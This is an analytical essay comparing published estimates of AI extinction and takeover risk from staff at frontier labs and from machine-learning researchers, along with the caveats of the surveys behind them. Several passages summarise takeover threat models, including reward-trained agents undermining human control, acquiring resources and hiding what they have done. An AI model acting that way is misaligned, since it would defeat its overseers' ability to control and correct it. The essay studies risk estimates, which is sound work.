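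Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a number that evening in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He wrote that Coxon was correct, that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He gave the figure as his own estimate, although he attributed the belief that extinction is possible to a group. The figure is also a lower bound, so someone who thought the risk was 40% could have written the same sentence. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

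He also called the risk from existing models low. According to GDN Online, he was worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point of threatening humanity, but he did not describe how that would lead to everyone's death. A low risk now is consistent with a risk of more than 10% over ten years if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. In its August safety report, Anthropic also saw a low risk that highly capable AI would carry out research and development on its own with catastrophic results, but it was less confident of this than before (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*).

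Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors), joined the discussion the same night. He wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause extinction or similarly bad outcomes, possibly within the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He gave no percentage either.

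Within a day, the press had changed the claim slightly. Maxwell's headline changed "more than 10%" to 10%, and her opening sentence added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon had given that timeframe, but Hubinger's runs until 2036.

### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

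On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he explained why he thought the danger had become acute.

Christiano's argument has two parts, the first of which concerns speed. If AI systems can do all the work of AI research, every improvement in training produces more and better automated researchers, which can then make further improvements. Christiano thought full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. If the feedback were strong enough, the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the transformer.

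The second part concerns the systems' goals. Developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward. Researchers have long thought that this might lead agents to undermine human control, acquire resources and hide what they have done. Christiano wrote that recent incidents had made this more than a theoretical possibility. Rapid acceleration would make alignment technically harder just as failure became more damaging.

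Christiano gave the figures only in a footnote, putting the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He called these "all-things-considered" estimates, which usually means they take other people's views into account, as Hinton's 10 to 20% does. He said they were meant to communicate roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

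The two numbers together imply that the danger grows. A 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three mean that the chance of disaster is 4% in the first year and about 6% in each of the next two. Whether Christiano was more or less worried than Hubinger is harder to say, because his figure covers a loss of control, after which he said that "most people could die", while Hubinger's covers extinction. If a quarter of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, Christiano's 15% corresponds to roughly a 4% chance of extinction from takeovers that begin within three years. Hubinger's "more than 10%" over ten years could easily be consistent with that.

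Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much Christiano's new position had influenced his wording. One found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, but assumed he would have put it even more strongly if he were not a director. Another asked whether he had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement, which he had not discussed publicly before, and said he holds no OpenAI equity. Such agreements matter for a record of public estimates because former employees who signed one may have reasons to keep quiet that the public doesn't know about.

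### The public reaction

Coxon's post had more than 125 million views when Mint published *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns*. MyJoyOnline reported an early count of 9.6 million for Hubinger's. Some readers dismissed the posts as marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned share sale, while others believed them and were appalled. Newport, in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, was used to former employees making such claims and found it more shocking that current Anthropic employees had agreed with one.

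Critics also complained that the warnings came without evidence. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon had produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and had proposed no legislation. VandeHei and Allen, who thought it would be reckless not to take the researchers seriously, conceded that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". This is a fair criticism of the posts as evidence, because neither Coxon nor Hubinger explained how he had reached his view, so outsiders could not judge whether their worry was justified.

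Other experts were divided. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. Gary Marcus, a researcher and long-standing critic of the AI industry, agreed that AI could worsen dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but saw no credible way for it to wipe out humanity in the near term. The British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Axios reported that US Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed banning superintelligence, invited colleagues to a briefing on what he called AI's "extraordinary dangers".

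### The frominside.ai interviews

At the end of September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published a series of video interviews at frominside.ai. Palisade wanted people from the labs to address the public directly, outside social media. It recorded 22 current and former employees and released 12 of the interviews at launch. The participants had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the only one from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, who had already left.

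Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, quotes him calling that "ridiculously high". Like Hubinger, he gave a minimum, but he set no deadline, so his figure covers a longer period and may reflect less concern about the next ten years. He also said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

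Both men were talking only about extinction, and a person's estimate for other catastrophes can be much higher. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, an anonymous member of a major lab's alignment team gave a 25% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, but an 85% chance that it would permanently disempower humanity.

Irving gave the highest figure that the press picked up. He has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit he co-founded. In the video he compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, and Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes the sentence without a condition. In a post on X in mid-October, however, Irving made the 50% conditional on someone creating superintelligence, and described it as expressing his own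 uncertainty. His unconditional estimate is therefore lower unless he regards superintelligence as certain. Someone who shared his 50% but thought superintelligence 70% likely would put the overall chance of extinction at 35%, ignoring other routes to it.

An interview that Irving recorded in June suggests why he settled on 50%. As Reed summarises it, Irving thought that the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. He expected a "phase shift" once models surpassed human intelligence, after which experience with weaker systems might be a poor guide. He may have said 50% because he had no good reason to lean either way, which is a weaker basis for the number than strong evidence on both sides would be.

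Other participants gave no percentages. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would lead to a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or everyone's death. Kokotajlo said that a superintelligence would have close to the power of a god and that probably no one would control it.

Palisade says that the sample is not representative. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, Palisade explained that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were most likely to agree, and that members of safety teams were over-represented. Palisade also says that it broadly agrees with Coxon. The series is good evidence that some lab employees hold these views sincerely enough to go on camera, but it does not show how common such views are inside the companies.

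### Whose estimates have moved

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI working on safety, put the chance of AI doom at 2% in early 2023 and at 5–50% by October 2026. He said the newer range depended on the definition of doom, and he counted all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. This broad definition could account for part of the apparent rise, and perhaps most of it.

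Christiano has the longest record of public estimates. In December 2021 he told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that he expected humanity to lose 10 to 20% of its potential to misaligned AI, averaged over good and bad futures. He said he would expect to lose close to 100% if he knew that people had failed at alignment as badly as possible. In his April 2023 breakdown, he put the probability of AI takeover at 22%. He thought a takeover would destroy most but perhaps not all of humanity's potential, so the two estimates are close.

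His expectations about timing have changed much more. In 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* described his timelines for very powerful AI as "relatively modest": a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If a takeover requires such AI, his estimate for a takeover by 2030 could have been at most 15%, and only if he thought such AI was certain to take over. Multiplying the 15% by his overall takeover figure of 22% gives about 3%. His actual estimate was probably somewhat higher, because an early arrival would leave less time to prepare. In September 2026, he put the chance of a loss of control by September 2029 at 15%.

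Christiano went further in November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wiblin (2026) published the text in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months.

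Christiano did not put a number on this "high risk", and said there was no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to base one on. He gave a rough figure only for a world in which developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, where a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect anyone to go quite that fast, but he still thought the risk was "exceptionally high" after allowing for realistic government responses.

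These words are stronger than those from September, but the probability behind them is not obviously higher. Many people would call a 15% chance of losing control of the planet exceptionally high. Christiano also told his listeners that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths there. For AI to overtake it, a listener's chance of dying because of AI would need to be above about 20%, because cancer would account for a quarter of the remaining 80%, which is also 20%. In 2023 Christiano already thought there was a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, so his most alarming claim requires little or no increase on what he had written three years earlier.

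He did give reasons for thinking that the danger was closer. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that in two months he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two thirds, based on data in which he had low confidence. He cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person around ten hours, on which the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. He also argued that AI had brought more progress in mathematics during October than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as asking, "what if the same thing happened in machine learning?" He thought the fields were similar enough for this to be possible, although machine learning is messier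 and depends more on scarce computing power.

Others weakened the condition on the lecture's 50% estimate when they repeated it. In his introduction, Wiblin first described the risk as perhaps as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, then spoke of driving it "down from 50%", as if that were the current estimate. 24tv.ua's *Член совета директоров OpenAI заявляет, что уже через год мы можем оказаться* (2026), citing the website Futurism, attributed to Christiano an estimate of about 20% that misaligned AI would kill, enslave or otherwise gravely harm people within a year. That would be five times his September estimate for loss of control over the same period. The 20% figure is second-hand and describes a different outcome, so it is weak evidence that his estimate has changed.

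### Other warnings in November

Mother Jones collected other remarks from the same few weeks that, like Christiano's, sounded more urgent. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration as AI improves AI, would apparently be "happening in 2027 after all", and that he was scared, sad and angry. He attached no new p(doom) to this statement about timing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR and is married to Christiano, said that some evidence "naively" implied extreme superintelligence within a year. She expected that systems produced by such a feedback loop could very easily overpower human civilisation.

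A METR report of 5 November prompted much of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it was proprietary, so outsiders could not examine the data to judge whether Christiano and Cotra were right to be more alarmed. OpenAI then published richer data of its own and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Mother Jones reported that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

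## How estimates differ by employer and role

Claims that one company's staff worry more about AI than another's rest mostly on the impressions of people who have worked there. One survey offers some numbers, though they are from 2021 and cover only people who worked on long-term AI risk. Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) asked respondents who employed them and whether they did technical safety research, strategy and governance research, or both. The published chart shows organisations by colour and types of researcher by shape.

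### The 2021 survey by organisation and role

Of the 44 respondents, 27 named an employer. Five worked at MIRI, and the other 22 worked at OpenAI, FHI, Open Philanthropy, and CHAI or UC Berkeley. Nobody named DeepMind, although a contact there had received the survey to pass on. Either no one at DeepMind replied, or those who did were among the 17 who left the field blank.

The MIRI group gave much higher estimates than the rest. On the second question, about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the mean was 40% with the five MIRI respondents and 35% without them. That implies a MIRI average of a little under 80%, or between 70% and 86% allowing for rounding. A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with five people. But 17 people at MIRI received the survey, and the five who replied and named their employer may have been more worried than the others.

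Respondents from FHI seem to have given relatively low estimates. Bensinger listed the respondents whose answers were the same or nearly the same on the chart, and six of them were from FHI. Five gave about 10% for the first question, about too little technical safety research, and between 10% and 15% for the second. The sixth gave 20% and 40%. The list also includes one technical researcher from OpenAI, who gave 25% and 30%, and one from CHAI, who gave 10% and 15%. These eight people are not a fair sample of their organisations, because the list includes only people whose answers were close to someone else's, and extreme answers are less likely to meet that condition.

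The difference between technical and strategy researchers is harder to interpret. Among researchers who named MIRI, FHI, CHAI or OpenAI, 10 of the 15 technical researchers answered the first question with more than 10%, but only one of the other four did. If role made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least this lopsided in the same direction about one time in six. At least two of those four worked at FHI, so the low answers could reflect the employer as much as the role. The split also depends on the cut-off, because two technical researchers answered exactly 10%. Counting answers of 10% or more would raise the technical total to at least 12 of 15.

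The survey shows very little about OpenAI. Subtracting the known researchers at the other organisations leaves at most about nine from OpenAI, all of whom worked on long-term AI topics. In a group that small, replacing one answer of 10% with one of 90% moves the mean by about nine percentage points, which could easily change OpenAI's position relative to CHAI or Open Philanthropy. The survey also went to people who had recently left OpenAI, but their answers are not identified, so it cannot show whether they were more worried than those who stayed.

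The difference between MIRI and other safety groups is therefore the best supported one discussed here. Staff at Conjecture, another safety organisation, also gave unusually high estimates, with a median of 70% in 2023. Neither organisation is a frontier lab, and the evidence about the labs is weaker.

### Anthropic and the other labs

Coxon's resignation posts offer the most direct comparison of two frontier labs. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while at Anthropic the stakes were "well-understood" but staff felt locked in a race they had to win because they trusted no one else to act responsibly (TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces the posts). He told the BBC a few days later that his colleagues feared the danger could arrive within two years, and that some people in the industry were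 thinking of buying land because they expected instability, according to Dnes.bg's *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството*.

Coxon is one of the few people who could compare the two companies from the inside, but he worked at them at different times and for unequal periods. He spent three years in pretraining across both jobs, and Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that he left OpenAI earlier that year, so he was at OpenAI for most of that time and at Anthropic for only months. Alarm was growing across the industry during those months, which included the Hugging Face hack. Some of the difference he saw between the companies may therefore reflect changes across the industry between 2024 and 2026.

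Some evidence supports his impression. On a programme carried by the public broadcaster TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar described a community that focuses heavily on AI risk and doom scenarios, and said many of its members work at Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks also endorsed Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, though neither compared Anthropic with OpenAI.

The probabilities published by individuals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not show a clear difference between the companies, because the figures overlap and cover different outcomes and deadlines. Anthropic's staff plausibly worry more on average than OpenAI's, but the evidence does not show by how much, or whether the same is true of Google DeepMind's staff.

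The clearest apparent contrast is Meta, but it comes from one employee, LeCun, a well-known sceptic who gave the lowest figure of all while he worked there. Several people in senior AI roles at Meta signed the July 2026 letter about the pace of AI development, including Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk.

### Sceptics inside the labs

After Coxon resigned, the BBC spoke to several former employees of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubted that AI would develop to the point of causing mass death. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, says that some answered the recent warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". They argued that claims about extinction often rely on very hypothetical scenarios and lack concrete evidence. One former OpenAI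 employee, who had known Coxon there, thought his fears seemed exaggerated because he gave so little detail. For example, Coxon had mentioned AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how.

Two of the people quoted gave their names. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. Rishub Jain spent seven years at DeepMind and founded a safety research company, Sampura Research, in summer 2026. He said people reacted with irony partly because the warnings were old, and AI company staff had not suddenly realised the previous week that AI would kill everyone. He thought experts' views were more nuanced than the debate suggested, and pointed to practical problems such as users and hackers bypassing models' safety restrictions.

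These replies are strong evidence against the claim that everyone building AI expects a serious chance of extinction. People who speak anonymously have less reason to please an employer or the public, and some of them found the idea laughable. But the BBC's account, like Coxon's posts, contains no probabilities. Fraser denied that a disaster was inevitable, but someone who puts the risk at 10% would agree with him. Jain's point that the idea is old is compatible with almost any estimate. The former OpenAI employee was criticising Coxon's argument, and the danger could be real even if that argument is poor.

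Anthropic is not among the companies mentioned. This is consistent with Coxon's description of its culture, but the BBC may just have found more willing sources elsewhere.

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who writes about Silicon Valley's AI subcultures, has collected views more systematically. She interviewed researchers from frontier labs for about an hour each, asking how optimistic or pessimistic they were about AI. The conversations were off the record, and some of the researchers were friends or acquaintances. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in June 2026, she said almost all of them had no idea what career advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. Although their politics and other views on AI varied widely, she found a "quiet consensus" that mass job losses would come within a few years.

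Sun did not report a similar consensus on extinction. According to Qureshi's summary, she found that many researchers expect mass job displacement and that "some" see a chance of their technology killing everyone. If that is right, the typical lab researcher's main worry is economic, and Coxon and Hubinger belong to a smaller group. However, Sun's best-known question was about a teenager's prospects, which invites an answer about jobs. She also spoke before the Hugging Face hack and the public warnings of September.

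Sun also observed that "doomer" has become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, suggesting someone who would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. A researcher who wants to avoid the label has a reason to give a low p(doom) or none, although Qureshi notes that technical safety work suffers less from this stigma, partly because Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers have warned about the risks. Sun met influential people who did not care whether humans stay in control, or would even prefer AIs to run things, though she did not think this view was common in the labs. Someone who holds it might expect an AI takeover and still give a low p(doom), because they would not count the takeover as a catastrophe.

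### Safety teams and capabilities staff

There is little data on whether safety teams give higher estimates than the people who make models more capable. The 2021 survey did not set out to reach capabilities staff, and almost all the lab employees who have published a number worked on safety or ran a company. Safety teams' estimates are probably higher, because people who think the risk is negligible have little reason to choose safety work, and people who think it is very high might refuse to do capabilities work.

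Some capabilities staff have also expressed concern. Coxon came from pretraining. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself "if things are moving too fast", and that he was not sure. This doubt is notable from someone in his position, but it is about speed, and he may think extinction very unlikely.

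Some sceptics work on safety too. Jain, who runs a safety research company, was more interested in defending a nuanced view than in endorsing the alarm. Safety researchers at the labs also disagree among themselves, and some, such as Shah at Google DeepMind, do not expect catastrophic misalignment by default. Safety and capabilities staff probably differ in their estimates, but the size of the gap is unknown.

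### Executives and researchers

Marks thought more senior staff tended to be more concerned, and Coxon thought executives toned down their fears in public. If both are right, Sam Altman, whose public position is merely that the risk is above zero, may privately believe it is much higher.

Many critics think executives instead overstate the risk. Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that people have often dismissed executives' predictions of disaster as a way to advertise how powerful their products are, or to encourage regulation that favours the largest companies. On this view, Amodei's estimate of 25% and that of up to 20% from Elon Musk, who runs xAI, may be higher than their real estimates. An outsider cannot tell from the published number alone whether it is biased, or in which direction.

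Executives also differ among themselves. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed it, but the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. If two executives at one company can differ this much, an average for "executives" would depend heavily on which companies it included.

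Marks's remark is the only direct evidence that concern rises with seniority, and it is one person's impression from a company that may be unusual. He did not give a reason, but senior staff tend to be older, to have worked on AI longer and to see more unreleased results, any of which could affect their views. Ghaffary describes Coxon as a rank-and-file employee, so high concern is not limited to senior staff.

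### People who left and people who stayed

Former employees are prominent in the public record, and two of them, Duvenaud and Kokotajlo, gave the highest figures. One reason is that they risk less by speaking out. In June 2024, a group of current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for the freedom to raise their concerns publicly. The list of signatories in Going Concern's *The Internet Is Rife with AI Buffoonery This Week* includes eight former employees, six of whom gave their names. Of the five current employees on the list, only Nanda did, and the other four, all at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Counting only named signatories would therefore understate support for the letter among current employees.

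By September 2026 this had changed somewhat, and current employees who spoke openly sounded much like those who had left. Hubinger, who remained at Anthropic, said publicly that Coxon was correct. Marks said he stayed because he hoped his research would reduce the chance of extinction, and that many staff at AI companies "desperately want to slow down". People with the same estimate can therefore stay at a lab or leave, depending on whether they think working there reduces the risk or adds to it.

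People also leave for reasons unrelated to their p(doom). NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists several who left over their concerns, including Leike and Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Leike then joined Anthropic. Alex Turner, also listed, left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. He had earlier been sceptical of the standard account of AI takeover, so unless he has changed his mind, his departure is better evidence of his view of military uses than of his estimate of the chance of losing control of AI.

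Some former staff reject the idea that AI could cause extinction. Sara Hooker, who once worked at Google and later co-founded the company Adaption, said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction "isn't a credible risk". She worries more about misinformation, AI agents with access to bank accounts, and a few large companies deciding who gets to build the technology. She also recalled that Altman once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, although it now seems quaint. Former staff range from sceptics like Hooker and those interviewed by the BBC to Duvenaud, so they may be no more worried on average than current staff, although their views are easier to hear.

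### The July 2026 letter

The largest collection of lab employees' views is the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One published version had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, and the total later passed 1,300. Besides safety researchers, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan.

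More than a thousand people signed the letter, which warns of a "real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it but does not mention extinction or give a probability. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Because competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. NDTV called this a demand for a slowdown, but the signatories ask only for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary.

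People with very different estimates could agree to such a request. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might want an option to slow down, much as people insure their houses against unlikely fires. Someone who puts it at 80% might sign because the request is a start, or refuse because it is too weak. The signatories include Mann, Amodei and Leike, whose published figures differ widely.

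The comments that some signatories added vary in the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". Laura Weidinger of Google wanted assurances that the technology would serve the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help show that others also saw a possible need for coordination. Only Gao's comment clearly implies a substantial risk to human survival.

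The letter cannot show what share of lab staff are concerned without information on how many employees saw it and chose not to sign, and why. Signing probably carried less risk than in 2024 because so many senior people were on the list, and some junior staff may even have felt that their employer expected them to sign.

### The lack of representative data

None of the surveys, interviews or letters discussed so far collected probabilities of catastrophe from a representative sample of a frontier lab's staff. The samples came from safety networks, journalists' contacts or people who volunteered.

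A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has a more suitable group of participants, because it is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, developed the survey with Coventry University. The questions cover the concerns employees know about, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. In mid-2026 AIWI was still planning a report on the results.

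Those results could show whether fear of retaliation keeps worried staff quiet, which would help estimate how much the public record understates their concern. They are unlikely to produce a p(doom) for each company, because the listed topics do not include the probability of a catastrophe, respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI says it does not compare or rank companies. Participation is also voluntary, and people with something to disclose have the most reason to take part.

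To settle how estimates differ by employer and role, a survey would have to invite a random sample of each company's staff, define the outcome and the deadline, and record each person's role and seniority. Most of the people invited would also have to answer. Suppose a fifth of a lab's employees replied and gave a mean estimate of 30%, while the rest would have given a mean of 5%. The survey's mean would be 30%, but the true mean for the company would be 10%.

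## How far the figures exceed those of general machine-learning researchers

Researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences also think an AI catastrophe is a real possibility, though they give it a lower probability than safety researchers do. In the latest large survey, their median estimate was 10% and their mean was 18%. The February 2026 survey of safety leaders, whose question was the most similar, had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

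### How ESPAI works

The figures for general researchers come from ESPAI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Her team writes to everyone who recently published at certain venues and whose email address it can find. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and rounds since 2023 have added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. People therefore qualify by publishing, regardless of their views on AI risk, whereas the organisers of the safety surveys chose whom to invite.

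The team also tries to get answers from people with no interest in the subject. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, says the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents received $50, and people who did not reply got many reminders. The team wrote to about 20,000 people that year, and 2,778 took part, which Grace counts as a response rate of 15%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's two questions about catastrophe. All respondents answer the first. They are asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

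The second question makes no such assumption. It asks directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each person gets one of three versions at random:

- **General version:** future AI advances cause this outcome, at any time.
- **Control version:** humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it.
- **100-year version:** future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

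Because a random draw decides who sees which version, any difference between the answers comes from the wording or from chance.

### Results from 2023

The 2023 round took place in October, eleven months after ChatGPT launched. Its results are now mainly useful for showing how much the wording of the questions affects the answers.

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
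| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" effect of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version and compares it with answers from an audience at Harvard. The mean usually quoted for the 100-year version is 14.4%. Both means are well above the medians, as in most surveys of safety researchers.

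The control version has the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. A consistent person would never give it a higher probability than the general version. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers also differ less than the medians do, since 47% of people gave at least 10% in the general version and 51% did in the control version. Respondents favour round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small change in answers moves the share past one half.

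### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the team invited 19,874 people who had published at the six venues in 2023, got 2,052 replies (a response rate of 10%), and analysed answers from 1,580 people after removing those it had invited by mistake.

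On the general version, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Press reports, such as SMARTmania's, also give a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers, but those answers combine all three versions, for which the exact mean was 18.2%. Fewer people answered the general version alone, roughly 750 if AI Impacts gave it to half the respondents, as in 2023. Quoting 1,489 as the sample for the general version therefore probably makes it look about twice as large as it was.

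The median for the general version had doubled since 2023 because a small shift in answers had again moved it from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Across the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023.

Portfolio reports that the organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier labs, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. The results are therefore a better guide to the views of academic machine-learning researchers than to those of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate the Hugging Face hack and the public warnings of September 2026.

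### The size of the gap

The general version of ESPAI and the question put to safety leaders before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security describe nearly the same outcome, but differ in other ways:

| | Safety leaders | General researchers (ESPAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | December 2024 |
| Outcome | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
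| Cause | Any | Future AI advances |
| Deadline | 2100 | None |
| Median | 25% | 10% |
| Mean | 34% | 18% |

The median is 2.5 times that of general researchers, and the mean is about 1.9 times theirs. Both gaps are 15 or 16 percentage points. The disagreement is substantial, but nowhere near the orders of magnitude that would separate the two groups if general researchers put the risk at one in a thousand.

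Two of the remaining differences probably make the gap look too large. Only the safety leaders could count disasters unrelated to AI. They also answered 14 months later, after AI had advanced considerably, and general researchers might have given higher figures by then too. The safety leaders also left out anything after 2100, which makes the gap look smaller. This deadline probably matters less, because in 2023 adding a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by only about two percentage points.

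The factor of 2.5 is also sensitive to small changes in the responses. If the share of general researchers answering 10% or more had been a few points lower, their median would probably have been 5% again and the factor would have been 5. The means do not jump in this way, but they depend more on the highest estimates.

Comparing the spread of answers avoids both problems. About a quarter of general researchers (26%) gave 25% or more, compared with at least half of the safety leaders. The contrast is sharper at the low end, where almost half of the general researchers gave less than 10%, whereas three quarters of the safety leaders gave 14% or more and none gave less than 5%. Many machine-learning researchers are as worried as a typical safety leader, but almost no safety leaders think the risk is small, while a large group of general researchers do.

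Two earlier surveys of safety researchers allow rougher comparisons, because they used broader definitions than ESPAI. The safety researchers who answered in August 2020 gave a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI, twice the 5% that general researchers gave to ESPAI's general version in 2022. In May 2021, another group of safety researchers gave 30% for a drastic loss of future value from AI that does not do what its deployers intend, three times the 10% that general researchers gave to ESPAI's control version a year later.

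About six months before ESPAI's 2023 round, the staff of Conjecture answered questions worded almost exactly like ESPAI's. Their median on the control question was 70%, seven times the general researchers' median. On the question covering all AI-related causes, it was 80%, 16 times as high as the general researchers'. No other survey of safety researchers matches ESPAI's questions as closely, but Conjecture's staff are also the least representative group. The size of the gap depends mostly on which safety researchers are in the comparison. Between 2020 and 2026, their median ranged from 10% to 80%, while ESPAI's stayed at 5% or 10%.

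### How other methods change the general figure

General researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2023, when the same people had to divide 100% among five effects of high-level machine intelligence, they gave "extremely bad" effects a mean of 9%. That is little more than half the mean for the general version, even though this question assumes that the technology exists, which ought to raise the figure. People may have given a lower figure because they had to leave room for four other outcomes, and some may also have counted disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

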